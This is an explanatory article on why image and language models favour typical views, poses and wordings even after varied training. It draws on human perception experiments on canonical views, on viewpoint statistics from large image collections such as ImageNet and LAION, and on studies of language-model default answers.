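# Why Varied Training Data Does Not Remove Models' Preference for Typical Views, Poses and Framings

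## What counts as a canonical presentation, and what needs explaining

Neural networks are the programs behind image recognition, image generators and chatbots. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside a network until its outputs on the training examples are close to the desired ones. Even networks trained on very large and varied data tend to do best on objects, scenes and problems in their usual form, and they often give the usual answer when the input is unusual. This needs explaining because one might expect a network with enough varied examples to handle a thing equally well however it appears.

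### One kettle, many photographs

A canonical presentation is the view, pose or wording in which a thing is most often or most readily presented. For example, suppose someone photographs a kettle from all around and at several heights, both upright and lying on its side. If asked to choose one "picture of a kettle" from the set, most people would probably choose much the same one, with the kettle upright and centred, seen from slightly above, and its spout and handle both visible.

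Viewpoint is where the camera stands relative to the object. Pose is how the object itself sits, such as upright, tipped over or upside down. Framing is what the picture includes, so a close-up of a kettle's lid and a distant shot of the kettle in the corner of a kitchen differ in framing. Viewers cannot always tell viewpoint and pose apart in a photograph. Tipping the kettle towards the camera changes its outline in the same way as raising the camera above it, and only the table and the light look different. In text, wording is the counterpart of viewpoint and pose, since the same sum can be stated in plain or outlandish words.

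In the narrower sense that psychologists use, a canonical view is the viewpoint people prefer for an object and recognise it from fastest. It may not be the one photographers use most. Stewart, Fleming and Schütz (2024), in *A simple optical flow model explains why certain object viewpoints are special*, complain of a confusing array of terms. They use "canonical" for views that tend to be oblique and show most of an object's surface, and "cardinal" for views along a main axis, such as a pig seen from the front.

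An accidental view hides an object's shape through chance alignment. For example, if a kettle is seen from an angle where its body covers both spout and handle, it could be mistaken for a pot or a ball. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for such views in *Not all Views are Created Equal* using image models' features, the long list of numbers a model produces for each picture. They used household objects rendered at every five degrees of a full turn and measured how far the features at each view were from those at neighbouring views. They called a view unstable if a small turn changed the features a lot. A wooden side table had no unstable views, while a painting had two, both edge-on. A high-backed cushion had one that did not look accidental, which the researchers attributed to the view's rarity in training.

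A view can be hard for a model because it shows too little of the object (an accidental view) or because it was rare in the model's training data. Across nine models, the sets of accidental views overlapped moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement), while the sets of merely rare views hardly overlapped (0.12). This is roughly what we would expect if accidental views depend on geometry, which is the same for every model, and rare views depend on each model's own training. The views were sorted by a rough automatic method. For CLIP, one of the nine models, which matches pictures to captions, the method agreed with a human annotator's labels only 69% of the time.

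### What the training data look like

The training distribution describes what a network learned from and how often each kind of thing occurred. It usually has a long tail, meaning that a few cases are very common and most are rare. Words are the standard example. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) uses a scale on which one point means a tenfold difference in frequency and a score of 3 means about one occurrence per million words. Its common words score between 3.5 and 5.5, and its rarest group scores between 1.2 and 2.2, or about one occurrence in every 6 to 60 million words. Pictures of kettles also have a long tail, in which upright kettles are common and kettles seen from underneath are rare.

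Invariance means giving the same output when the input changes in a way that should not matter. A program that names objects should output "kettle" whichever way up the kettle is. A program that controls a robot arm grasping the kettle should change its output with the kettle's orientation, so what counts as a failure depends on the task.

An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the training data in some respect, which needs to be stated. A photograph of an upside-down kettle may be out of distribution in pose but ordinary in colour, lighting and background. The label also does not distinguish rare inputs from absent ones. For example, Michalkiewicz's group note that a model may mistake a mattress seen from the front for a closed laptop. They attribute this to the training data containing far more closed laptops than mattresses from that angle, which could be true even if the data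 include some mattresses.

### Three things "varied" can mean

People who call a data set varied may mean that it has many examples, wide coverage or even density. Coverage refers to which combinations of object and presentation occur in the data at all, and density to how many examples fall at or near a given combination. Here are three invented collections of kettle photographs.

| View of the kettle | Small and even | Large and narrow | Large and uneven |
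|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Upright, from slightly above | 100 | 97,000 | 96,000 |
| Upright, level with the table | 100 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| From behind the handle | 100 | 0 | 700 |
| From straight above | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| From below | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Lying on its side | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 600 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The large, uneven collection shows kettles in all six ways, but it holds 2,400 pictures of the most common kind for every one of a kettle on its side. Collecting ten times as many pictures in the same manner would raise the number of pictures of sideways kettles to 400, four times as many as in the small, even collection, but the ratio would stay the same. Whether that would help depends on whether a network needs some fixed number of examples near each case or whether common cases crowd out rare ones in proportion to their share, and we can't tell which from the counts alone.

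The data also has to cover each object from every viewpoint. A collection might show chairs from below and kettles from above, and so include both objects and both viewpoints, but have no kettles from below. With 1,000 kinds of object and six views, there are 6,000 combinations to cover, and ten kinds of background would raise that to 60,000.

Researchers who measure the diversity of text make nearly the same distinctions. Nguyen and Ploeger (2025), in *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*, borrow from ecology the difference between richness (how many species there are) and evenness (how balanced their numbers are). They point out that adding data generally helps richness, or at least does not hurt it, but may do nothing for evenness and could even reinforce an imbalance. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, add disparity, or how different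 the categories are from one another. Six pictures of a kettle taken five degrees apart, for example, are six views but cover only a small range of angles. To keep these properties separate, they built series of data sets with exactly 10,000 items each, changed one property at a time, and checked whether 21 existing diversity scores moved in the right direction. Several alternatives beat the most commonly used score on all three properties. We therefore learn little about density from a report that a data set is "diverse", even if it includes a score.

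### Two effects, easily mistaken for one

The canonical advantage is the gap in accuracy or speed between canonical and other presentations of the same thing as input. For example, Hunyuan3D 2.0 builds a three-dimensional model from a single picture. In *Twist and Compute* (2025), researchers turned the input picture by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The upright picture gave the best result for airplanes, chairs and cars, while turned pictures produced collapsed wings and duplicated chair legs.

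In *Adam's Law*, a study of language models, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite school mathematics problems in more common and in rarer words, and kept only the versions that all three annotators judged to have the same meaning. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, solved 71.5% of the problems in common wording and 63.6% in rare wording. But the instruction for the rare versions was to use "less common, more complex words", so complexity may explain some of the eight-point gap.

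The advantage can also be small. White and Arase tested whether models assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical counterpart, and replaced common words with very rare ones while keeping the grammar fixed. The models assigned the resulting sentences far lower probabilities, but their accuracy at identifying the grammatical one fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points across seven models.

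The default output is the answer or behaviour a model produces when the input does little to decide between alternatives. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to name a tree in one word, and 95% of the answers were "oak". Asked to pick any word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. Something similar happens with images. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) had Claude-4.6 select one of several shapes. It selected the triangle every time when the instructions were in English, but switched to a different option when they were in French, though the images were the same.

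In those cases no answer is wrong. But models also give the default when the input calls for a different answer, and then it is an error. *CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 models that answer questions about images. The models counted the parts of things correctly in 91.6% of normal pictures but in only 49.5% of pictures with an altered count, where most of their wrong answers were the usual count.

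A model can show either effect without the other. Hunyuan3D's collapsed wing shows an advantage for upright pictures but no return to the usual output, since airplanes don't usually have collapsed wings. Answering "oak" to "Name a tree" is a default without a canonical advantage, because the request is ordinary and has no unusual version on which the models do worse. When both effects might be present, the errors help to tell them apart. If a model identifies 60 of 100 upside-down kettles correctly and its other 40 answers are scattered over helmets, lamps and bells, it has trouble reading the picture. If all 40 are "bowl", a default is probably causing the errors.

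An accuracy gap alone does not show which effect caused it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1, an early model built to reason at length before answering, decoded simple ciphers with 92% accuracy when the hidden message was probable text and 47% when it was improbable. The task stayed the same while the probability of the correct output varied.

The two effects can also have the same cause. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changed a few words in well-known riddles to remove the trick, so that the plain answer became the right one. The better the models could recite a riddle from memory, the more often they solved it and the more often they failed the altered version.

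### The puzzle and its rival answers

A network whose training data already include unusual presentations still does best on the usual ones, and its responses drift back to the usual answer. At least four explanations could account for this, and more than one could be true.

The most mundane explanation is that the data are still uneven. On this view, "varied" has meant that a dataset is large and covers many views, and nobody has yet tried training at scale on data in which every view appears about equally often. *Every9D-22M* (Sommer, Akopyan and Kortylewski, 2026) gives an example of the effect of uneven data. In ImageNet3D, an existing collection, the pictures cluster around the height from which people usually take photographs. A model trained on it judged an object's orientation to within 30 degrees in 58.6% of test pictures from the same collection, but in only 10.2% of pictures from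 the paper's new collection, which shows objects almost evenly from all sides. The new collection is also far larger, but the difference in size cannot explain why the first model did so badly on it. A model trained on the new collection scored 38.2% there and only 30.9% on ImageNet3D. A bias towards usual views evidently helps when the test pictures also show usual views. Such a bias is a prior, meaning what a model expects before it takes the present input into account.

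Perhaps, instead, some views carry more information about the object. Neither a person nor a network trained on perfectly even data could recognize a painting seen edge-on. CLIP's top five labels included the correct one for 69% of stable views of household objects, 43% of rare views and 3% of accidental views. Working with human viewers, Stewart and colleagues could predict from geometry alone which views make small rotations easy to notice. They calculated how far the points on an object's surface shift in the image as it turns, without using any data on how often people had seen the object. If differences in information are the main explanation, evening out the training data will leave much of the gap in place, and people and networks should struggle with the same views.

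Networks may also generalise only locally, so that training on one combination of object and view helps with similar combinations but not much beyond them. Training on a thousand images of chairs seen from below would then do little to help a model recognise a kettle from below. *4MT-VLM* (2026) reports a result consistent with this explanation. The model Qwen3-VL-235B recognised a scene 90% of the time from the view it had been shown, but only 19% of the time after a turn of 45 degrees or more. People scored 100% and 82%. Larger models did better on the first task but not on the second. However, the test measures the effect of any change of view, whether or not the new view is unusual, and turned views may also be scarce in the training data, so other explanations remain possible.

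The last candidate is about responses. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, and a separate step called decoding picks one. If "oak" has a probability of 30% and no other tree has more than 10%, a decoder that always takes the top word will output "oak" every time, even though the lean in the data is mild. Training can also strengthen the lean, especially in the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

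The answer a model favours is often not the most common one in the data. Parikh calculated that if answers were drawn in proportion to ordinary word frequency, the winning answer would make up 12% of the total on average, but in the models' output it made up 63%. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, among them "lighthouse" and the name "Elias". The later training data for one of those models, OLMo 3, are public, and fewer than 4% of the stories in them contain any of the 11 words. Balancing the photographs or texts might therefore remove a canonical advantage without changing a default like this one.

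## Experiments on how people see objects from different viewpoints

People also do best on usual views, and psychologists have tried to explain why since the early 1980s. They can invent objects nobody has seen before, show every view equally often, or hand viewers an object to turn. These methods let them separate causes that nearly always occur together in ordinary photographs.

### The first experiments on canonical views

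The term "canonical view" comes from *Canonical perspective and the perception of objects* (1981), in which Palmer, Rosch and Chase reported four experiments. *What object attributes determine canonical views?* (Blanz, Tarr and colleagues, 1996) describes these experiments. In the first, participants rated 12 photographs of each of 15 familiar objects, taken from the front, back, side, top and angles in between. In the second, they pictured an object from its name and described how much of each surface, such as the front or top, they could see. In the third, they photographed each object from the view they liked best, and independent raters judged which surfaces the photographs showed. All three tasks gave much the same preferred views, usually three-quarter views that show the front, a side and often the top.

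In the fourth experiment, participants named the objects from the best view, the worst view and two views in between. They were faster with better views. Liter, Tjan and colleagues (1997) report in *Viewpoint Effects in Naming Silhouette and Shaded Images of Familiar Objects* that people were quick and accurate with side views and with views 30 to 45 degrees round from the front and 12 to 15 degrees above the ground. People were slower and made more errors with views from behind or from high above.

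Liter and colleagues also ran a naming experiment with 12 people and 18 objects. People named animals 143 milliseconds faster from the side than they had named the same animals from behind in the previous round, but for manufactured objects the difference was only 9 milliseconds. Three-quarter views of animals lost their advantage when the pictures were black silhouettes. People took 244 milliseconds longer to name an animal's silhouette in three-quarter view than they had taken a round earlier from the side. So the features that make a three-quarter view of a cow easy to recognise must lie largely inside the outline.

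People also remember objects better when they have seen them in canonical views. In an experiment by Gomez, Shutter and Rouder, people studied 171 objects and later recalled the names of 41% of those they had seen in canonical views and 33% of the others. Stevenage, Walpole and colleagues (2014) describe the experiment in *Testing the reliability of hands and ears as biometrics*.

### Turning familiar and nonsense objects

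Palmer, Rosch and Chase had people rate photographs, which limited them to fixed views. Blanz and colleagues let people turn three-dimensional computer models with a ball-shaped controller and recorded the exact angle they settled on. (Blanz, Tarr and Bülthoff published a journal version under the same title in 1999.) In the first experiment, 64 people chose the views they would use in a brochure to give customers the best impression of each object.

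People's chosen views of familiar objects clustered tightly. They looked at cows, cars and chairs from slightly above, at 8 to 15 degrees on average, and mostly from 35 to 42 degrees to one side of the front. They turned the teapot so that both the spout and the handle were visible. They chose views of aircraft from above and below but avoided level views, in which the wings look like thin lines. They also set familiar objects close to upright, and chairs were within five degrees of upright in 85% of trials.

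The nonsense objects had no shared best view, and people left them at any tilt. But people avoided views in which one part hid another, and they rarely looked at a W-shaped object edge-on, where it would have looked like a bar.

Blanz and colleagues concluded that familiarity matters most, with a clear but smaller contribution from geometry. However, the comparison does not fully isolate familiarity, because replacing a teapot with a nonsense object also removes the object's use.

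In a second experiment, 45 people read an object's name, imagined the object, and then turned the model to match their mental image. Palmer, Rosch and Chase had found that people preferred the same views when imagining objects as when photographing them, but here the preferences differed. Many people imagined a straight front or side view, and they often imagined the airplane exactly level, an angle people had avoided for the brochure. Most imagined a shoe from straight above, as they would see it on their own foot, though the instruction to imagine a "right shoe" may have encouraged this. Blanz and colleagues suggest that a photograph should show as much as possible, while a mental image has to be simple enough to hold in mind. An object can therefore have more than one canonical view, depending on the task.

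### Frequency, geometry and use

These preferences have three main possible causes. People may favour the views they have seen most often. They may favour views that show a lot of the surface and change little when the object turns slightly. Or they may favour the view from which they use the object, such as a teapot with its handle towards the pouring hand. For most familiar objects, all three explanations predict the same view. For example, people mostly see a teapot from where they pour, and both the spout and the handle are visible from there.

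The evidence that use affects the preferred view is the weakest. In the brochure task, 13 of 21 right-handed people turned the teapot's handle to the right, while the left-handed people split evenly. When imagining the teapot, 26 of 33 right-handed people put the handle on the right, but this is weak evidence for an effect of use because 24 of the 33 also imagined the cow, which has no handle, from its left side. However, Bourganos and Walther (2025) found in *Canonical Field Approximation* that left- and right-handed people prefer mirror-image views of objects with one handle, with the handle towards their dominant hand. They think earlier studies missed this because their rating methods were coarser, although Blanz and colleagues had recorded exact angles. Bourganos and Walther's conference abstract does not give the size of the effect.

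Knowing how people would use a scene also adds little to predictions of which view they prefer. Ehinger and Oliva, in *Canonical views of scenes depend on the shape of the space*, had people turn around inside 624 panoramic photographs and choose the best snapshot. The amount of space visible in a view predicted the choices fairly well, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The position of walking paths scored 0.62, but only because views along paths also tend to show a lot of space. Combining the two gave slightly worse predictions than visible space alone.

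The evidence for an effect of viewing frequency is stronger. Blanz and colleagues report that Tarr (1995) gave people extensive practice at recognising new objects from a few arbitrarily chosen viewpoints, and that they became faster and more accurate at those views than at others. Practice alone can therefore create a canonical advantage for a view that has no other advantage.

People see their own face mostly in mirrors, but they see other people's faces from many sides. Laeng and Rouw (2001), in *Canonical views of faces and the cerebral hemispheres*, reported that the canonical view of a familiar face was 22.5 degrees from full front, while the full-front view was best for people's own faces. Stevenage and colleagues note that this is consistent with people preferring the views they see most often, but warn that how often we see a view may depend on what we use the object for. For example,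 people face a mirror because they want to see their face from the front.

The face results may also partly reflect the design of the experiments. In tests where people learn a face from one view and must recognise it from another, a three-quarter view is 45 degrees from both the front and the profile, which are 90 degrees apart. *Reassessing the 3/4 view effect in face recognition* reviews experiments on unfamiliar faces and finds that the advantage of three-quarter views in such tests usually vanished once the angle between the learned and tested views was the same across conditions.

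If frequency matters, things that people see from many sides should have a smaller canonical advantage. Stevenage and colleagues tested this with hands, which people see in many positions, and ears, which they do not. Fifty untrained people and two anatomy experts had to pick, from ten pictures, the one showing the same hand or ear as a target picture, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The target was always in a good view, the one most people imagine, and the ten pictures were all in a good, medium or poor view.

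| Correct matches | Good view | Medium view | Poor view |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hands, untrained people | 52% | 45% | 23% |
| Hands, one expert | 100% | 90% | 33% |
| Ears, untrained people | 63% | 27% | 17% |
| Ears, one expert | 87% | 70% | 40% |

A medium view reduced untrained people's performance much less for hands than for ears, as predicted. But the researchers concede that ears may simply be harder to match when the view changes. The results for poor views also show that varied experience has limits. Although most people have seen their own hands from every side for decades, untrained people did less than half as well with the poor view as with the good one, and even the hand expert's score fell from 100% to 33%.

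An object's geometry affects how well people recognise it from a given view, even when all views are equally familiar. Edelman and Bülthoff (1992) showed people made-up objects, shaped like bent paper clips or amoebas, turning through a wide range of views. Although people had seen every view equally often, they later recognised the objects faster and more accurately in still pictures of some views than others. These differences shrank in a second session. Logothetis and Pauls (1995) trained monkeys to recognise paper-clip objects from many viewpoints. The monkeys became almost equally good at all the familiar views, even though individual cells in their visual cortex still responded to particular ones. Equal exposure therefore does not prevent an advantage for canonical views, but enough practice across the views can remove most of it.

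Cutzu and Edelman (1994), in *Canonical Views in Object Representation and Recognition*, found that the best view of an object differs from person to person, which suggests that geometry alone does not determine it. They used random wire objects that were new to everyone, and one person's best view was often one that others could hardly recognise. Cutzu and Edelman suspected that people remembered the same object in different ways, for instance as a Hebrew letter or as a star, and that a different view best preserved each likeness.

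Cutzu and Edelman also asked what makes a view hard for a given person. Response times depended on how far the features in the picture had shifted from their positions in that person's best view. They did not rise steadily with the angle from that view, as they should if people recognise an object by rotating it in the mind. This suggests that people compare what they see with a few remembered pictures, which resembles the explanation that networks generalise only locally.

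### How much a small turn changes the picture

Stewart and colleagues also measure shifts in the picture. Their optical-flow model, which uses only the object's shape, works in four steps:

1. Take a three-dimensional computer model of an object and draw it from 72 angles, five degrees apart.
2. For each point on the surface, work out how far it moves across the picture between one view and the next. Leave out points that are hidden in either view.
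3. Average these distances to get one number for each view.
4. Plot the numbers around the full turn, and measure how steeply the curve rises or falls at each view.

In symbols, if *p*ᵢ(θ) is the position of point *i* in the picture at angle θ, and *N* points are visible in both views, then the height of the curve is

*F*(θ) = (1/*N*) Σ |*p*ᵢ(θ + 5°) − *p*ᵢ(θ)|.

If a 20-centimetre stick lies flat and is seen end-on, turning it five degrees about its middle moves each end sideways by 8.7 millimetres (ignoring perspective). The same turn moves the ends by 5.9 millimetres when the stick starts at 45 degrees, and by only 0.4 millimetres when it starts side-on, because the ends are then moving almost straight towards or away from the viewer. For any long object, such as a pig, a plot of this sideways movement against viewing angle will have roughly the same shape, with peaks at the front and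 back and troughs at the sides.

To compare the model with people, the researchers showed people two views of an object for half a second and asked whether they were the same. For 32 of 34 objects, people noticed a small turn more easily from the front or back than from an oblique view. For the 13 objects that had computer models, the curve was flatter at the front and back than at the oblique views, and the difference in steepness helped to predict how much more easily people noticed a turn from the front or back of each object.

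They then asked 50 people to turn ten nonsense objects until the "front" faced them. The choices clustered around the peaks and troughs of the curve. How often people had seen each view cannot directly explain this, since nobody had seen the objects before. The researchers suggest that people may have learned from animals and other familiar things that fronts tend to be narrow and symmetrical, and then applied this to the new shapes. If so, even a preference that geometry predicts can be partly learned.

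The model predicts which turns people will notice, not which views let them name an object. People easily notice when a pig seen from the front turns a little, but Palmer, Rosch and Chase found that three-quarter and side views were better for naming.

### Detection without naming, and the help of a scene

Naming is a fairly late step, so a slow answer may mean that the viewer had trouble finding the word. In *Typical viewpoints of objects are better detected than atypical ones*, Center, Gephart and colleagues (2022) used a task that required no naming. They flashed a picture, covered it with a scrambled pattern, and asked only whether it had shown an intact object or a "melted" version of one. They set the length of the flash for each person so that about 82% of answers were right, which took about 94 milliseconds on average.

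In the first experiment, the unusual views showed household objects turned in depth, so different surfaces were visible. The 20 participants were right about 86% of typical views and 79% of unusual ones. Their sensitivity, which corrects for a habit of answering "intact" and is zero for guessing, was 2.70 for typical views and 2.32 for unusual ones. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how much of the picture the object filled.

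In the second experiment, the researchers rotated the typical picture itself, usually by 180 degrees, so the object was upside down but the same surfaces were visible. Sensitivity was 2.86 for upright objects and 2.77 for rotated ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. A repeat with 43 people gave 2.83 and 2.76. Across both groups, the data were about five times as probable if rotation had no effect on sensitivity as if it had one. A small effect is still possible, and the researchers estimated they would need 243 people to detect one of the size they had measured.

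This counts against frequency as the main cause, at least for detection. On a seven-point scale of typicality, participants rated the rotated pictures 2.4 and the objects turned in depth 3.3. If people detect an object less well the less often they have seen it that way, detection should have dropped more for the rotated pictures. It dropped less, presumably because rotating a picture hides no part of the object. But rotation does affect naming. Center and colleagues cite experiments by Jolicoeur in which people took longer and made more errors the further an object was from upright. Frequency may therefore act later than geometry does, when people connect what they see with what they know.

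Outside the laboratory, people also know what kind of place they are in when they see an object. In *Viewpoint dependence and scene context effects generalize to depth rotated three-dimensional objects*, Kallmayer, Võ and Draschkow (2023) showed 32 people a word, then a scene for 300 milliseconds, and then an object on top of the scene. Participants decided whether the object matched the word. The object appeared either from the front or tipped by 120 degrees, the angle that people found hardest in earlier tests. The scene was either a likely place for the object, such as a kitchen for a cup, or an unlikely one.

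A fitting scene reduced the loss of accuracy when the object was tipped into an unusual view, but made no significant difference to accuracy when the object faced the front. People also took longer to respond to the tipped view, with an average of 645 milliseconds compared with 558 for the front view, and this delay was about the same whether or not the scene fit the object.

The result doesn't establish that the scene helps people see the cup, because the analysis included only trials in which the word and the object matched. A kitchen might also make people readier to answer "yes" to "cup" by default when they can't tell what the object is, which would raise the score because "yes" is the correct answer on all of these trials.

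### What toddlers choose to look at

Everyone in these experiments had years of experience seeing objects, including in photographs, so their preferences might just reflect the views they had been shown. Toddlers have had less time to pick up such preferences, and they spend a third to a half of their waking hours handling objects.

In *Visual Sensitivities in Toddlers' Hands Provide a Foundation for Shape Perception*, Pereira, Endejan and Smith (2026) gave 90 children aged 12 to 38 months simple objects to explore, one at a time, while a small camera on each child's forehead recorded what was in front of them. In 37% of the 3,664 frames analyzed, the object's longest axis was within ten degrees of perpendicular to the line of sight, so the children saw it at nearly full length. Random turning would produce such views in 17% of frames. The children also tended to hold this axis horizontal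 or vertical.

The children did not consistently hold objects in adults' canonical views. The views they favoured are closer to the straight views that adults imagined in the study by Blanz and colleagues. *Early biases and developmental changes in self-generated object views* (Pereira, James and colleagues, 2010) found that biases towards flat-on and upright views grow rapidly over the first three years and are also strong in adults, but age made little difference in the 2026 data.

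At least part of children's preference for these views is visual. *Some views are better than others* (2014) tested whether children choose the easiest ways to hold a toy, turn towards interesting surface details, or prefer certain shapes in the picture. Holding does play a part, since in the 2026 study the long axis was near full length in 40% of frames with two hands on the object and 32% with one. But *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* reports that the bias is stronger when the object sits inside a transparent sphere, which is equally easy to hold whichever way the object faces.

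Even when every view is available, children show themselves some views of an object far more often than others. Their choices make those views the frequent ones, so it is hard to attribute a human preference to frequency alone. Pereira and colleagues think this selectiveness may be useful. They predict that a narrow set of views in which the long axis is easy to find will teach a person or a machine about three-dimensional shape more efficiently than a complete set. If they are right, an even spread of views may not be the best training data.

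### Separate traces in machines

If frequency and geometry both affect networks, some weak views should depend on a network's training data, and others should be common to all networks. The nine image models that Michalkiewicz and colleagues compared showed signs of both. The experiments on people suggest two further tests. Extra training examples of an arbitrary view should give a network an advantage at that view, as practice did for Tarr's participants. Training on all views equally often should still leave some views harder than others, at least at first, as it did for the people who watched Edelman and Bülthoff's objects turn.

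Upside-down pictures are a good way to test the effect of how often a view is seen, because turning a picture over hides no part of the object. If a network names upright kettles correctly and upside-down ones wrongly, hidden surfaces cannot explain the errors. The cause must be what the network learned, or a design that does not treat the two orientations alike. Comparisons with people also need to control viewing time, because people can spend longer on a difficult view, while many image networks do the same amount of computation for every picture.

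Ordinary photographs are a poor test of why a network does better on some views, because the people who take them have the preferences described above. They tend to choose views that show a lot of the object, and those views then become common in the training data. A network could do better on these views because they show more of the object or because it saw them more often in training.

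## Which viewpoints large image collections contain

In collections of web photographs, even those with many millions of pictures, the views people prefer are far more common than other views. Researchers have established this by counting views in search results, estimating camera angles, and rebuilding a well-known collection in a different way.

### The commonest view in an image search

Mezuman and Weiss (2012), in *Learning about Canonical Views from Internet Image Collections*, searched Google Images for 12 kinds of object from the experiments by Palmer, Rosch and Chase. They sorted the top results by hand into piles of similar views, using 400 pictures each for cars, horses, shoes and steam irons and 100 for each of the other eight. For 11 of the 12 objects, the largest pile showed the view that people had preferred in those experiments, or its mirror image. The exception was the horse,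 whose most common view online had come second in people's ratings.

Sorting pictures by hand can take hours, so they looked for a faster method. If every picture came with its camera angle *x*ᵢ, one could estimate how crowded each view *x* is with

*f*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ exp(−‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖² / 2σ²).

Each of the *n* pictures adds a small hump centred on its own view, σ sets the width of the humps, and the most common view is where their sum is highest. The formula uses only the distances between pictures, so Mezuman and Weiss replaced the unknown angles with a 512-number summary of each picture. The summary records how strongly edges of eight orientations and four sizes appear in each cell of a four-by-four grid. Two kettles photographed from the same side should have similar summaries, although the background also affects them. A person then glanced at the pictures nearest the peak to check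 that most of them showed the same view.

This method agreed with the hand sorting for 10 of the 12 objects. On 715 tourist photographs of Notre-Dame in Paris with known camera positions, it also picked the same photograph as a calculation from the true angles.

Mezuman and Weiss applied the method to about 600 ImageNet categories, most of them mammals. ImageNet is a collection of labelled web pictures that researchers have long used to train and test image recognition. In more than 60% of the categories, the most common view was from the side or the front, and in 20% it was an oblique view that shows more of the object's shape. For cats and apes, it was often a close-up of the face.

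These views often differ from the ones people see in daily life. We mostly look down on dogs, but many of the most common pictures show them from their own height. We see cars from the side as pedestrians and from behind as drivers, while the typical photograph shows them at an angle. A network trained on web pictures therefore learns from what people choose to photograph and post, which has a different mix of views from what a person grows up seeing.

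The method usually found the same preferred views in Yahoo's results and in ImageNet as in Google's results, even though those two sources shared almost no pictures with Google's. This is some evidence that the preference does not come only from Google's search engine, which might itself favour typical pictures.

### How far the pictures are from an even spread

We also need the whole distribution, because even the most common view could be a small share of the pictures. If photographs showed cars equally often from every direction, each ten-degree slice would hold 2.8% of them. In two collections of real car photographs, PASCAL VOC and CMU-Car, the pictures cluster around two opposite directions. A graphics program can produce a set that covers every direction equally by placing virtual cameras all around a model of a car.

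*Puffin-World* (Liao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures camera tilt on a much larger scale, using a model to estimate it in about 44.5 million images from 28 collections. Roll is sideways tilt, which makes the horizon slope. Pitch is tilt up or down, with negative numbers meaning down. The spread in this table is the standard deviation.

| Collection | Images | Spread of roll | Average pitch | Spread of pitch |
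|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet | 1.33 million | 7.8° | −7.8° | 15.7° |
| Open Images (web photographs) | 8.32 million | 6.2° | −3.1° | 14.8° |
| CC12M (web pictures with captions) | 10.9 million | 5.7° | −2.8° | 11.8° |
| EgoObjects (head-worn cameras) | 0.24 million | 8.0° | −24.5° | 15.3° |
| TartanAir (computer-generated scenes) | 0.31 million | 15.1° | −5.3° | 23.8° |

If people held cameras at every roll angle equally often, the spread would be 104 degrees. CC12M is eight times the size of ImageNet, but its images vary less in tilt on both measures. Images in the small computer-generated collection vary the most in tilt.

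These are a model's estimates and may miss some extreme tilts. They also describe only the camera, so the table would not show that a level camera had photographed a kettle from behind or a kettle lying on its side.

Framing is also uneven. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) measured the boxes annotators drew around objects in ImageNet. In most categories the object sits near the centre, and on average its box fills about half the picture. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports an extreme case, the Tibetan terrier. The researchers marked the dogs' eyes by hand and found that almost every picture was a centred close-up of the face.

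### Photographers and fixed cameras

Large image collections contain some viewpoints more than others because people choose what to photograph and then which photos to post. Leung, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *OOWL500*, point out that the range of viewpoints depends on the object. People photograph trees from all angles and distances, but pictures of dogs tend to be close-ups of faces, and ImageNet's teapots mostly appear from the side.

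The same selection affects the test pictures if they also come from the web. A recogniser that fails on dogs seen from behind can still get an excellent score if the test contains hardly any. Leung and colleagues also note that ImageNet has 1,000 pictures of chairs but none that show the same chair from two sides, so a network trained on it has no examples of how one chair's appearance changes with the viewpoint. To collect such pictures, they flew a small drone around 500 objects and photographed each from eight directions.

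But views can be uneven even when nobody's taste is involved. In *Attribute Descent*, Yao, Zheng and colleagues (2022) estimated the viewpoints in traffic-camera pictures by adjusting the viewpoint settings in a graphics program until its images resembled the real ones. On an ordinary two-way road, vehicles appeared mainly at two angles, because they were driving either towards the camera or away from it. At junctions, the angles were more varied.

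Filming all the way round an object removes much, but not all, of the unevenness in viewpoints. The video-based collection by Sommer and colleagues shows objects almost evenly from all sides, but it still has slightly more views from the front and from a little above.

### Choosing pictures by their captions

The makers of ImageNet searched the web for each category and paid people to look at the results and keep the pictures that showed it. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2024) asked what the collection would have looked like if its makers had selected pictures by text alone.

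LAIONet is a set of 822,000 pictures in 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. It is drawn from LAION-400M, which pairs 400 million web pictures with the text that accompanied them. LAIONet includes a picture only if its text contains one of ImageNet's names for a category and is close in meaning to the category's name and dictionary definition, as measured with CLIP. The second condition matters for words such as "puma", which on the web usually refers to a brand. LAIONet also excludes pictures that fit several categories or have the category's name written in them.

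In almost two-thirds of categories, LAIONet's pictures were significantly less alike than ImageNet's, as measured by comparing CLIP's features for pairs of pictures within a category. Networks trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet, and they tended to do worst in the categories where LAIONet was more varied than ImageNet. LAIONet's pictures do not seem to be harder in themselves, since CLIP's accuracy on the two sets differed by only about two points. However, CLIP may have had an advantage because it was used to help choose LAIONet's pictures.

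Shirali and Hardt explain the difference by what the selector can see. A caption such as "our new kettle" fits a photograph taken from any side, so choosing by caption cannot favour one side over another unless the caption mentions it. In symbols, if *X* is the picture, *T* its text and *S* the decision to keep it, then

*p*(*X* | *T*, *S*) = *p*(*X* | *T*).

If someone selects a picture using only its text, their choice gives us no information about the picture beyond what the text already does. This is not true when a worker looks at the picture itself, because the worker may reject a picture of a kettle that does not look much like a kettle.

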